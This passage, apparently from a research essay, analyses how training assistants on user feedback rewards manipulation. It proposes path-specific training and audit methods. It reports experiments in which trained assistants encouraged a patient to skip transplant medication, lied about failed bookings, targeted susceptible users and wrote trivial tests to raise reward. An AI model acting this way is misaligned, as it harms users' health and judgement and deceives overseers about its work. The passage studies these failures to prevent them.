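Whatever method they choose, developers have to save each simulated reply and reuse it wherever it appears in the calculation. Wu and colleagues stress that when the same hypothetical value appears twice in a path-specific effect, it must be the same value for a given person, not two independent draws. A program that generated a new default reply from the tenant for each later variable would break the link between those variables.

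The way a simulator links replies doesn't restore the control incentive if the delicate state always comes from the default conversation. Replaying a real session is riskier because the developer has to infer the user's traits from the transcript. Suppose flattery makes a tenant write a trusting reply, and the developer wrongly infers that she was trusting to begin with. The simulator will then give her a high level of trust in the default conversation too, and the assistant will get credit for trust it created. Developers can prevent this by inferring the user's traits only from what she wrote before the message they are scoring.

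## Training an assistant on whole conversations

Developers now train assistants on what happens after a message as well as on the message itself. Some use the user's next reply, and others have the assistant talk to a simulated user and reward it for how the session goes. Most of these methods credit a message for its effect on the user, regardless of how the message produced that effect.

### Learning from the next reply

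*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an assistant while people use it. After each assistant message, a second model reads the user's next reply and scores the message +1, 0 or −1. It does this several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. A user who writes "that worked" raises the reward, and one who has to ask again lowers it.

Some replies also contain a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first". The second model condenses the correction into a hint and adds it to the assistant's prompt. Training then shifts the word choices the assistant makes without the hint towards those it makes with it. Corrections are rarer than votes, but each one contains more information.

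Wang and colleagues tested the system with language models playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. Each had a preference that it didn't state in its opening message. The student, for example, wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it. An assistant that learned from all three took about 10 sessions on average to start meeting their preferences from its first answer.

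In the graph, $A_t$ affects the reward through the user state, along the path $A_t \to M_t \to R_{t+1}$. In the session about the sister, the remark about being taken for granted draws a long, engaged reply, which the second model might well count as a success. The reward covers only one turn, so the remark gets no direct credit for the fifth star, but it does get credit for any effect it has on the user before she next writes.

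In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) have a model rewrite poor answers using the feedback in users' replies, then train it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. They discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. In WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, they found that users tried again and gave some feedback in 26.5% of their messages, rising to 83% after the fifth turn. Only 1.25% of messages expressed satisfaction.

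But the user wrote the feedback after reading the original answer, so the feedback may express a wish that the answer prompted. If she had responded to the remark about her sister by asking for a colder draft, the method would have rewritten the first answer as a colder draft and trained the assistant to prefer it, even though she did not want one when she made her request. In the experiments, users were replying to ChatGPT, so the model in training could not have influenced them. The model could influence users if a developer repeated the process on its own conversations, which is the kind of continual learning that Jin and colleagues have in mind.

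For requests with no follow-up, the model instead writes 64 answers, and a reward model picks the best and worst using a summary of the user's preferences. No user reads these answers, so none can be rewarded for changing anyone. But the summary comes from the user's earlier conversations and treats everything in them as part of the user's fixed traits, $U$, including anything an earlier assistant put there.

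### Simulated users and session rewards

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) train assistants in simulated conversations of up to five turns. Two judge models read each finished conversation and score it from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores is the reward for the whole conversation. The judges also see a statement of the user's goal, which the researchers fixed before the simulation began. If the assistant talked the user into a different goal, the judges would therefore still have the original one. However, the assistant could raise its score by making the user easier to please, because the judges read the user's replies.

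In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user also judges the assistant. Before each reply, it writes a private thought about the assistant's last message and rates the message from 1 to 5. The assistant learns to maximise the average rating over the session. Each rating uses the arrow from the user state to the score, and this kind of summed reward lets early flattery regain its credit.

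Training this way raised the share of requirements that the assistant met on a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with a separate judge model raised it to 41.1% but took more than twice as much computation.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for completing a task with a simulated user. A coach model also reads the user's private thoughts and next message, then writes advice on how the agent could have anticipated what the user needed. Training moves the agent towards what it would have written with that advice. The paper calls the simulator frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed, but the user it plays still changes in response to the agent.

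| Method | Path from a message to its reward | Turns that count |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, next reply | $A_t \to M_t \to R_{t+1}$ | One |
| Jin and colleagues, rewrites | $A_t \to M_t \to R_{t+1}$, then back to a new version of $A_t$ | One |
| Jin and colleagues, preference summary | None through $M_t$ | One |
| Suh and colleagues | Through $M_t$ to the later replies, which the judges read | All |
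| Naous and colleagues | Through $M_t$ to the rating at that turn and every later one | All |
| Phan and colleagues | Through $M_t$ to the replies and the task result, and from private thoughts to the coach | All |

A path through the user state makes a control incentive possible, but an assistant might not learn to exploit it. In the next experiment, the assistant did learn to exploit it.

### The action-advice experiment

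*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gives the clearest demonstration. In its "action-advice" setting, a simulated user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, gambling or skipping medication. The setting covers eight kinds of harmful behaviour, with 3,200 opening messages for each.

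The session has two turns. The assistant gives its advice, and GPT-4o-mini estimates the probability that the user goes ahead. The program then decides at random, using that probability, whether she does. She tells the assistant what happened, and it answers. GPT-4o-mini rates both assistant messages from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view, and the session's score is the average of the two ratings. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise the rating of the second message.

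Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training. In each round, the researchers took the top sixteenth of sessions as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. Every assistant message in a chosen session became an example, so the advice got credit for the rating that came after the user had acted on it. With $D$ for the user's decision, the path is

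$$A_0 \to M_0 \to D \to R_1 \to A_1 \to Y.$$

The assistant learned to leave out harms, and users went ahead far more often. In one session, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to miss a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The trained assistant suggests "a little break". The patient skips the dose and reports feeling free, and the assistant replies with delight.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem, and the model scored better on them after training. In the 2025 ICLR version of their paper, Williams and colleagues report that after action-advice training, the model's scores fell from 0.14 to 0.11 and from 0.31 to 0.21 on two sycophancy tests, and from 0.12 to 0.10 on a toxicity test. Lower scores are better on all three.

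Filtering the training data didn't solve the problem either. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove sessions in which the assistant behaved harmfully, but it often failed to recognise the subtler harm in action-advice. In another setting, where the assistant had learned to lie about failed bookings, the filter stopped the lies, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking at all. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on these experiments, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive to manipulate in place. This is a reason to change what training rewards instead of screening out bad messages.

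Changing what earns credit would not fix every behaviour in the paper. In a therapy setting, some simulated users gave the assistant high ratings for encouraging their bad habits. When half the users were like this and everyone's opening messages were identical, the assistant used the conversation to identify them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of sessions with them and 20% of sessions with the others. The users who rated encouragement highly wanted it before the session began, so a path-specific objective would still reward encouraging them unless designers also marked the pleasure of being encouraged as delicate.

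Williams and colleagues admit that having harmful actions lead to better feedback is somewhat unrealistic. They reply that some real users probably do enjoy the first cigarette or the skipped dose, and that an assistant could learn to single them out. In the therapy setting, the assistant learned to target susceptible users even when they were only 2% of the population. The experiment therefore shows that this training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would with real users.

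Later work gives more reason to be cautious about the simulated users. Suh and colleagues asked 283 people to compare assistants during writing tasks. An assistant trained against a language model that had only been prompted to act as a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance. One trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1%. Williams and colleagues used the first kind of simulator, so some of what their assistant learned might not work on people. On the other hand, *Who's in Charge?* found that real users gave higher ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential, and Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators.

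### A path-specific version

No one appears to have published path-specific training for a multi-turn assistant. Williams and colleagues cite Farquhar and colleagues' proposal as a possible remedy, but doubt that any of the remedies they list is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions. The closest experiment, by Sahbane and colleagues, used games with a single exchange. Naous and colleagues mention that Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to deceive less by having a judge score every turn. That method depends on the judge noticing deception, whereas a path-specific objective would remove the reward for it.

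The training could work as follows, with $t$ as the turn that developers want to score:

1. Run a simulated session with the current assistant and stop just before message $t$. Save the history and the simulated user's state.
2. Let a fixed reference assistant finish the session from there. Save the user's delicate state at every turn.
3. Return to the saved point and send the candidate message instead.
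4. Let the user take in the information in the candidate message, but replace her delicate state with the one saved for the same turn in step 2.
5. Have her write a reply from this combined state, and let the current assistant answer it. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the session ends.
6. Have her rate the session from the combined state.
7. Do the same for several candidates, then make those that scored above average more likely.

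Only message $t$ should learn from this score, unlike in ordinary session training, which gives every message in a session the same reward.

Suppose that, in the transplant example, designers treat the patient's inclination to skip the dose as delicate. The reference assistant advises calling a doctor. The patient skips the dose with probability 0.8 if the first message encourages skipping and 0.2 if it advises calling a doctor. The patient rates either first message 6, then rates the second message 9 after skipping the dose and 6 after taking it.

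Under ordinary training, encouragement scores an average of 7.2 and the advice scores 6.3. In the path-specific version, the patient hears the encouragement but has the inclination the advice would have produced. The probability of skipping is then 0.2 for either message, so both score 6.3.

Researchers have already built some of the parts. The simulator in *Mind2Dialogue* reads a written record of the user's state before each reply and updates it afterwards, so a developer could overwrite the delicate entries in between. *Know You Before You Speak* has a component that predicts how a therapist's message will change the user's current state, giving probabilities for three stages of readiness to change. Step 2 needs this kind of prediction for whatever state designers have marked as delicate.

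### The cost of a ten-turn session

In a ten-turn session, a rollout from turn 1 runs for ten turns, a rollout from turn 2 runs for nine, and so on, so one rollout from each turn takes 55 simulated turns. Scoring only the messages the assistant sent requires two rollouts per turn, one for the default and one for the candidate. This adds 20 rollouts and 110 simulated turns to the original ten turns.

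Training usually compares several candidate messages. With eight candidates at each turn of a ten-turn session, path-specific training needs 80 candidate rollouts and 10 default ones, which add 495 turns. Ordinary training could score the same number of messages by running eight whole sessions, or 80 turns, so the path-specific version generates about six times as many turns.

| Session length | Eight ordinary sessions | Eight candidates at every turn | The same, looking only three turns ahead |
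|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 40 | 140 | 113 |
| 10 turns | 80 | 505 | 253 |
| 20 turns | 160 | 1,910 | 533 |

The cost grows with the square of the session's length, but most conversations are short. Suh and colleagues set their limit at five turns because that covers 91% of conversations in WildChat. They also suggest short rollouts that branch from real conversations, which would save money here too. The last column of the table counts only the turn being scored and the next two. Stopping there halves the cost of a ten-turn session but misses influence that takes longer to appear.

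Longer sessions may also be harder to train on. Williams and colleagues tried sessions of up to ten steps, but found training too unstable to produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training on one or two steps did. That instability would affect the path-specific version as well.

### Where the procedure breaks

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Save the user's state | A real session has no record of it, and an estimate based on later messages would include the assistant's influence |
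| Run the default | The reference session may end early, leaving no state to fill in |
| Fill in the delicate state | The simulated user may react to the candidate message anyway |
| Regenerate the replies | The score can depend on how the simulator reuses its random draws |
| Score | The simulated ratings may differ from those of real people |
| Update | The simulator may become less realistic as the assistant changes |

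Filling in the delicate state is probably the weakest step, because a language model playing the user reads the whole transcript, including the candidate message. If the message reads "your sister takes you for granted", the model may write an angry reply even when told that the user feels no resentment. The message would then still affect the delicate state, and the control incentive would remain.

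A developer could check for this by sending messages that differ only in how manipulative they are, while keeping the simulated user in the same delicate state each time. If her replies are angrier after the more manipulative messages, the step has failed. One remedy is to show her a plain summary of the candidate message, which would give her its information without its framing. Any manipulation in the choice of facts would remain.

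More realistic simulators may make this step harder. Suh and colleagues trained better assistants using simulators fine-tuned on real conversations, but Naous and colleagues note that such simulators are difficult to control. Their training data come from people whose feelings matched what they had just read. In this procedure, the simulators must play someone who has read five flattering messages and trusts the assistant no more than before, and few real transcripts contain such a person. Simulators that write out a private state before each reply are easier to edit, but developers would have to test whether the replies follow the edited state.

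The simulator prompt in *Mind2Dialogue* allows a simulated user's beliefs and values to change "only with genuine justification". A user who obeyed that rule would rarely fall for manipulation, so training would seldom reward it. The assistant might then look safe whether or not the path-specific procedure worked.

The simulated ratings are also only a rough guide to real ones. Naous and colleagues compared their simulators' ratings with the ratings people gave in 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing. The correlation was about 0.4, and lower for prompted models of the same size. A path-specific score is a difference between such ratings, and the effect of a single message may be small compared with the error.

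### Rewarding each message alone

Developers can avoid nearly all of this burden by rewarding each message separately, but the source of the reward matters. A reward based on the user's next reply, as in *OpenClaw-RL*, still passes through the user state. Having a judge score the message before any user reads it removes that path, though an assistant could still learn to flatter users if the judge liked flattering messages.

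MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") adds an overseer's forecast to a reward of this kind. In Farquhar and colleagues' formula, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s, a) = r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the forecast. The overseer may be a person or a model and may take as long as it likes, but it must not look at what actually happened next. The agent still has a control incentive on the overseer's approval.

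Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any program would pass, which raised its measured reward while the programs got worse. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were much better. They also found that the cheating could return if the approval depended on outcomes. This could also happen in conversations if approval depends on the user's reply, which is an outcome and the easiest thing to measure.

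In the tenant example, a reward for the current turn alone gives the assistant no reason to ask about the inventory. An overseer who knows tenancy disputes could see why the detail matters and approve the question. But an overseer who only predicted ratings would give even more approval to flattery. So designers still have to tell the overseer which kinds of later benefit count, the same choice they make when they mark approved paths.

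MONA also gives no credit for a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, since they thought strategies that overseers don't understand posed limited risks at the time.

To measure the practical drawbacks of a short horizon, Suh and colleagues trained one assistant to write single replies to real conversation histories, with the same judges and training algorithm as in their simulated sessions. They point out that this method gives the model no incentive to ask clarifying questions and that, because another assistant wrote the earlier messages, the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own.

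The single-reply assistant did slightly worse on a benchmark of real tasks, meeting 61.0% of the requirements, while the one trained on sessions with the fine-tuned simulator met 61.5%. The benchmark favours single replies because it scores only the last message of a conversation. In full conversations with five simulated users, the session-trained assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher with each. Single-reply training did better on the benchmark than session training with any of the prompted simulators, so training on sessions helped only when the simulated user was realistic.

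These results come from small assistants in general conversation, and the researchers didn't count the clarifying questions each asked. The loss could be larger in tasks like the tenant's, which depend on a missing detail. The judges also scored only how well the assistants served their users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra points came from better questions or from users who had become easier to satisfy.

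## Testing whether influence still builds up

A developer has to measure users as well as scores to find out whether a trained assistant's score comes from better help or from users who have become easier to please. For example, the developer could ask the tenant before and after the session how readily she would act on an answer without checking it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The developer would then compare the change in her rating with the change among tenants who talked to a plain reference assistant.

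### Why single turns are hard to audit

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed to compare two groups:

$$n = 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of people in each group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and $\delta$ is the difference the developer wants to detect. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 comes from rounding up $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 = 15.7$.

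A standard deviation of 20 points is realistic. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people discussed an everyday problem with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Their ratings changed by 3.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. With a standard deviation of 20 and an effect of half a point per turn, the rule gives these numbers:

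| What the developer tests | Effect in points | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | 0.5 | 25,600 |
| Ten turns whose effects all last | 5 | 256 |
| Ten turns, with a tenth of the accumulated shift fading each turn | 3.3 | About 600 |

A developer who tested each message on 256 people per group would detect a half-point effect only about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate for a message with no effect. All ten messages could pass even if the whole session moved users by 5 points.

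*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes a real case of influence applied in many small steps. The researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change belief the most. With two open-weight Llama models, this added 2.32 percentage points of persuasion over the conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns, so each choice would have added about a third of a point if the gain was spread evenly. With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting the total would take about 1,200 people per group, and detecting one turn's share about 58,000.

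Finding no difference isn't enough for an assistant to pass the test. With 256 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero is compatible with a 3-point shift. Developers should decide beforehand how large a shift they would accept, and pass the assistant only if the whole interval lies below that limit. For a limit of 2 points, this takes about 1,600 people per group even if the assistant has no effect.

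### Replacing one early message

A developer can test for lasting influence by picking an early turn and randomly sending either the message the assistant wrote or a plain version with the same content. The assistant then continues as usual, and the developer tracks the difference between the two groups until the end of the session. Fresh and Shin propose this kind of turn-level randomisation.

The developer can also ask users to rate a claim after every message, as Moore and colleagues did. People in their control condition rated the same kind of claim but talked about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. A control group like this shows how much ratings drift just because people are asked repeatedly.

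If the difference fades, the wording of that message probably had no lasting effect on the average user. But the groups can also converge because the assistant makes up for the replaced message by flattering more later, which would leave both groups with the same inflated trust. The developer can check for this by adding a third group that talks to the reference assistant throughout.

An assistant may pass the test even though training still rewards flattery at other turns, or with users unlike those in the test. If the test does find a lasting effect, it may be a side effect rather than the result of an incentive. To test for an incentive, a developer could repeat the test on assistants that differ only in their training objective, training each version several times to allow for chance. If those trained on the ordinary score had larger lasting effects, the developer could attribute the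 difference to the objective.

### Varying the number of turns

The developer can also randomly assign users to short or long sessions, for instance two or ten turns, and measure them at the end. Comparing short and long conversations in ordinary logs can't replace this experiment, because those users decide when to stop.

Suppose half of the tenants arrive ready to trust the assistant. Their trust rises by 8 points in the first turn, and they stay for ten turns because they enjoy the conversation. The other half leave after two turns with their trust unchanged. In the logs, long conversations appear to raise trust by 8 points more than short ones, although turns three to ten had no effect. The comparison can also understate the effect of longer conversations if people leave as soon as an answer has convinced them.

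Many persuasion experiments let participants choose how long to stay, including *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Comparing those participants by how long they stayed would introduce the dosage bias that Fresh and Shin describe.

Random assignment has two practical problems. Some people assigned to ten turns will leave after three, and the developer has to count them in the ten-turn group or the groups will again be self-selected. Longer sessions also take more time, which could itself affect the results. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that conversations with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns. But that stage of the study took 12.4 to 13.7 minutes for people who had a conversation and 9.1 minutes for those who didn't, so the design cannot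 separate the effect of the interaction from the effect of the extra time. A developer could give people in the short sessions a neutral task to make up the difference in time.

Any helpful assistant teaches its users more in ten turns than in two. The developer should therefore test the trained and reference assistants at both lengths, and check whether the extra turns change users more with the trained one. This compares two differences, so detecting a 5-point gap between them takes 512 people in each of the four groups.

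If the extra turns add nothing, influence has stopped growing by the end of the short sessions, but it may already be large. In Moore and colleagues' study, the participants who shifted substantially did so early on. An assistant would pass this test if it did all its persuading in the first two turns, or if training still rewarded it for influence but users had already moved as far as they were willing to go.

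### Adding up the single messages

Messages may also have more effect together than separately. A compliment might do little by itself but make the next piece of advice harder to question. To detect this, the developer compares the sum of the messages' separate effects with the effect of the whole session. Suppose two messages raise a tenant's trust by these amounts:

| | Second message plain | Second message flattering |
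|---|---|---|
| First message plain | 0 | 1 |
| First message flattering | 1 | 5 |

Each of the two flattering messages adds 1 point on its own in an otherwise plain session, for a sum of 2. Together they add 5, so the other 3 points come from combining them.

The result depends on how the other message in the session is worded. Removing either compliment from the fully flattering session lowers trust by 4 points, so the two effects sum to 8. If a fair coin decides the wording of the other message, each compliment adds 2.5 points on average. The two effects then sum to 5, the same as the effect of both compliments together, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the messages don't interact. It is safest to measure each message in an otherwise plain session.

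The assistant also has to keep the rest of the session plain. In the earlier example of tenants who doubt their case, the opening has an effect of 9.6 points when the assistant continues as usual, and the second message has an effect of 10 points. These add up to 19.6 points, less than the full 22, even though the messages don't interact.

This test needs the most participants because the errors in the separate estimates add up. Ten experiments on single messages and one on the whole session, all of equal size, would need 2,816 people in each of 22 groups to detect a 5-point gap, or about 62,000 people in total. A developer with a limited budget should first compare whole sessions with the reference assistant, and test individual messages only if that comparison finds a shift.

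If the messages' separate effects add up to the effect of the whole conversation, the messages don't amplify one another on average. They can still do harm, since ten half-point effects that add up to 5 points would pass the test. A mismatch isn't evidence of an incentive, because an assistant that flatters out of habit could produce one without being rewarded for it.

### Experiments with people

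Experiments that compare conversations with single messages give mixed results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with GPT-4o changed political opinions by 2.94 percentage points more than a 200-word message by the same model, an increase of 41%. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

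The extra persuasion may come from the number of factual claims rather than from flattery or growing trust. The chatbots were most persuasive when prompted to supply facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A conversation has room for more claims than a 200-word message. Some of this influence would be approved if the claims were accurate, but the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

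*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a set of experiments in Hebrew, found that single messages and live conversations were similarly persuasive, whether a person or a language model wrote them. As with the colorectal cancer trial, this result doesn't rule out influence building up over a conversation, because the conversations may have started out less persuasive than the single messages.

Other studies suggest that influence levels off. In the discussions that *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) analysed, the share of people who changed their position, or how strongly they held it, fell towards zero as the conversation went on. From turn 21 onwards, most kept the position they had. However, these late turns include only people who were still talking, and they may differ from those who had left. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people who received more words from the model didn't shift their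 values more, though the study was too small to detect a weak relationship.

In the longest experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave people a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue for or against a universal basic income (UBI), but only if the subject came up naturally. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics, 40% of the people assigned to a persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned UBI. Those given the pro-UBI version averaged 3.0 such conversations, and those given the anti-UBI version averaged 1.8.

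Low exposure makes an effect harder to detect. If persuasion moved the 60% of people who were exposed by 5 points and the rest not at all, the average shift would be 3 points, and the required sample would rise from 256 to about 710 per group. Leaving out the unexposed people would bias the result, since people who talk to a chatbot about economics probably differ from those who don't. The finding is also about deliberate persuasion on one political topic, whereas an assistant can flatter its users on any subject.

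*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with language models shifted people's opinions, compared with a control group, in every condition, even when the model had no instructions to persuade. In that condition, the effect was stronger among people who had initially disagreed with the model. So if the opinions of a trained assistant's users shift, a developer can't conclude from this alone that the assistant was aiming for it.

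### Simulated users and model judges

Simulations are cheaper and let researchers study harmful conversations without exposing anyone to harm. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots against nine rules meant to prevent unhealthy attachment, including rules against flattering users, claiming to have feelings and using tactics to prolong a conversation. In one experiment, three models answered 90 opening messages, and a small language model then played the user for three more exchanges. Judge models from other companies checked every reply.

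A later reply broke the rule in 45.9% of cases where the first reply had followed it, and in 82.4% of cases where the first reply had broken it.

The 45.9% figure is weak evidence that problems build up, because three more replies give a model three more chances to break a rule. The researchers had also paired messages with rules that at least one model had already broken when answering them, so a clean first reply may have been luck. The trend across turns is better evidence. Among cases with a clean first reply, the share with a violation rose from 25.6% at turn 2 to 31.5% at turn 4. Where the first reply broke the rule, the rate stayed near 68% at each later turn.

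Huang and colleagues also had 16 models answer the user's messages in 229 real conversations of two to five turns. In each conversation, ChatGPT's first reply had broken no rules, but a later one had. Grok 4.7 did best but still broke at least one rule in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of the opening messages in the main benchmark. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of replies. ChatGPT had written all the earlier assistant messages, so the results don't show how a model's own early messages affect the rest of a conversation.

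Both experiments measure what the assistant writes, not how the user changes. The judgments are also uncertain for flattery, the behaviour that matters most here. The main judge model agreed with human annotators on flattery 70% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 90% of the time.

*CogManip*, a benchmark by Yue and colleagues, does score changes in the user. GPT-4o played the user in its 13,000 dialogues, and a judge model compared the first and last turns to score the user's independence from 0 to 1. When the researchers averaged the scores for each model and scenario type, more manipulation went with less independence (correlation −0.89).

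That correlation probably overstates the effect on real people. The same judge gave both scores, and its manipulation scores correlated at only 0.459 with those of human annotators. The prompt also told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted a weakness. A user who followed this literally would waver at least once in 66% to 94% of dialogues with three such attempts, however good the assistant's arguments were.

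The assistants also had prompts, which gave them a hidden goal and described the user's vulnerabilities. The scores therefore show how models behave when told to steer someone, but not whether training has given a model its own incentive to do so.

The timing of the tactics is still useful for planning tests. Obfuscation was more common in early turns, fabrication and false claims of authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence towards the end. A developer who replaced only the first message could miss most of these tactics.

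Automated detectors are also a poor substitute for asking people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to its 1,035 real conversations. The best of their measures correlated at only 0.137 with how much people's beliefs changed. Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but most consistently overestimated or underestimated it.

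### When users and chatbots reinforce each other

Influence could build up fastest if each side strengthens the other's beliefs. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) simulated this in 300 conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's, and vice versa. The simulation shows how the model responds to paranoid messages, but a real user might have reacted differently.

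*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) looked for the same loop in real chat logs from users with delusional beliefs. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which chatbots and users influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which chatbots did not influence users. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, which suggests one way such a loop could work.

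This evidence is observational, and a worsening illness could make a user's messages more delusional over time whatever the chatbot wrote.

The simulation by Chandra and colleagues shows that a sycophantic chatbot can cause a spiral by agreeing with the user, even if it has no goal of changing her beliefs. Spirals became less common, but didn't disappear, when the chatbot could report only true facts or when the user knew that it might be sycophantic.

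The same simulation shows a weakness in tests that compare averages. When the chatbot is sycophantic in every round, half the users become confident in the falsehood and half in the truth, depending on which opinion they stated first. They all started at 50%, so their average belief stays there. The chatbot would pass all three session tests even though it had made nearly everyone more extreme. Developers can catch this by also comparing the spread of users' final beliefs, or by measuring how far each user moved towards the view they first stated.
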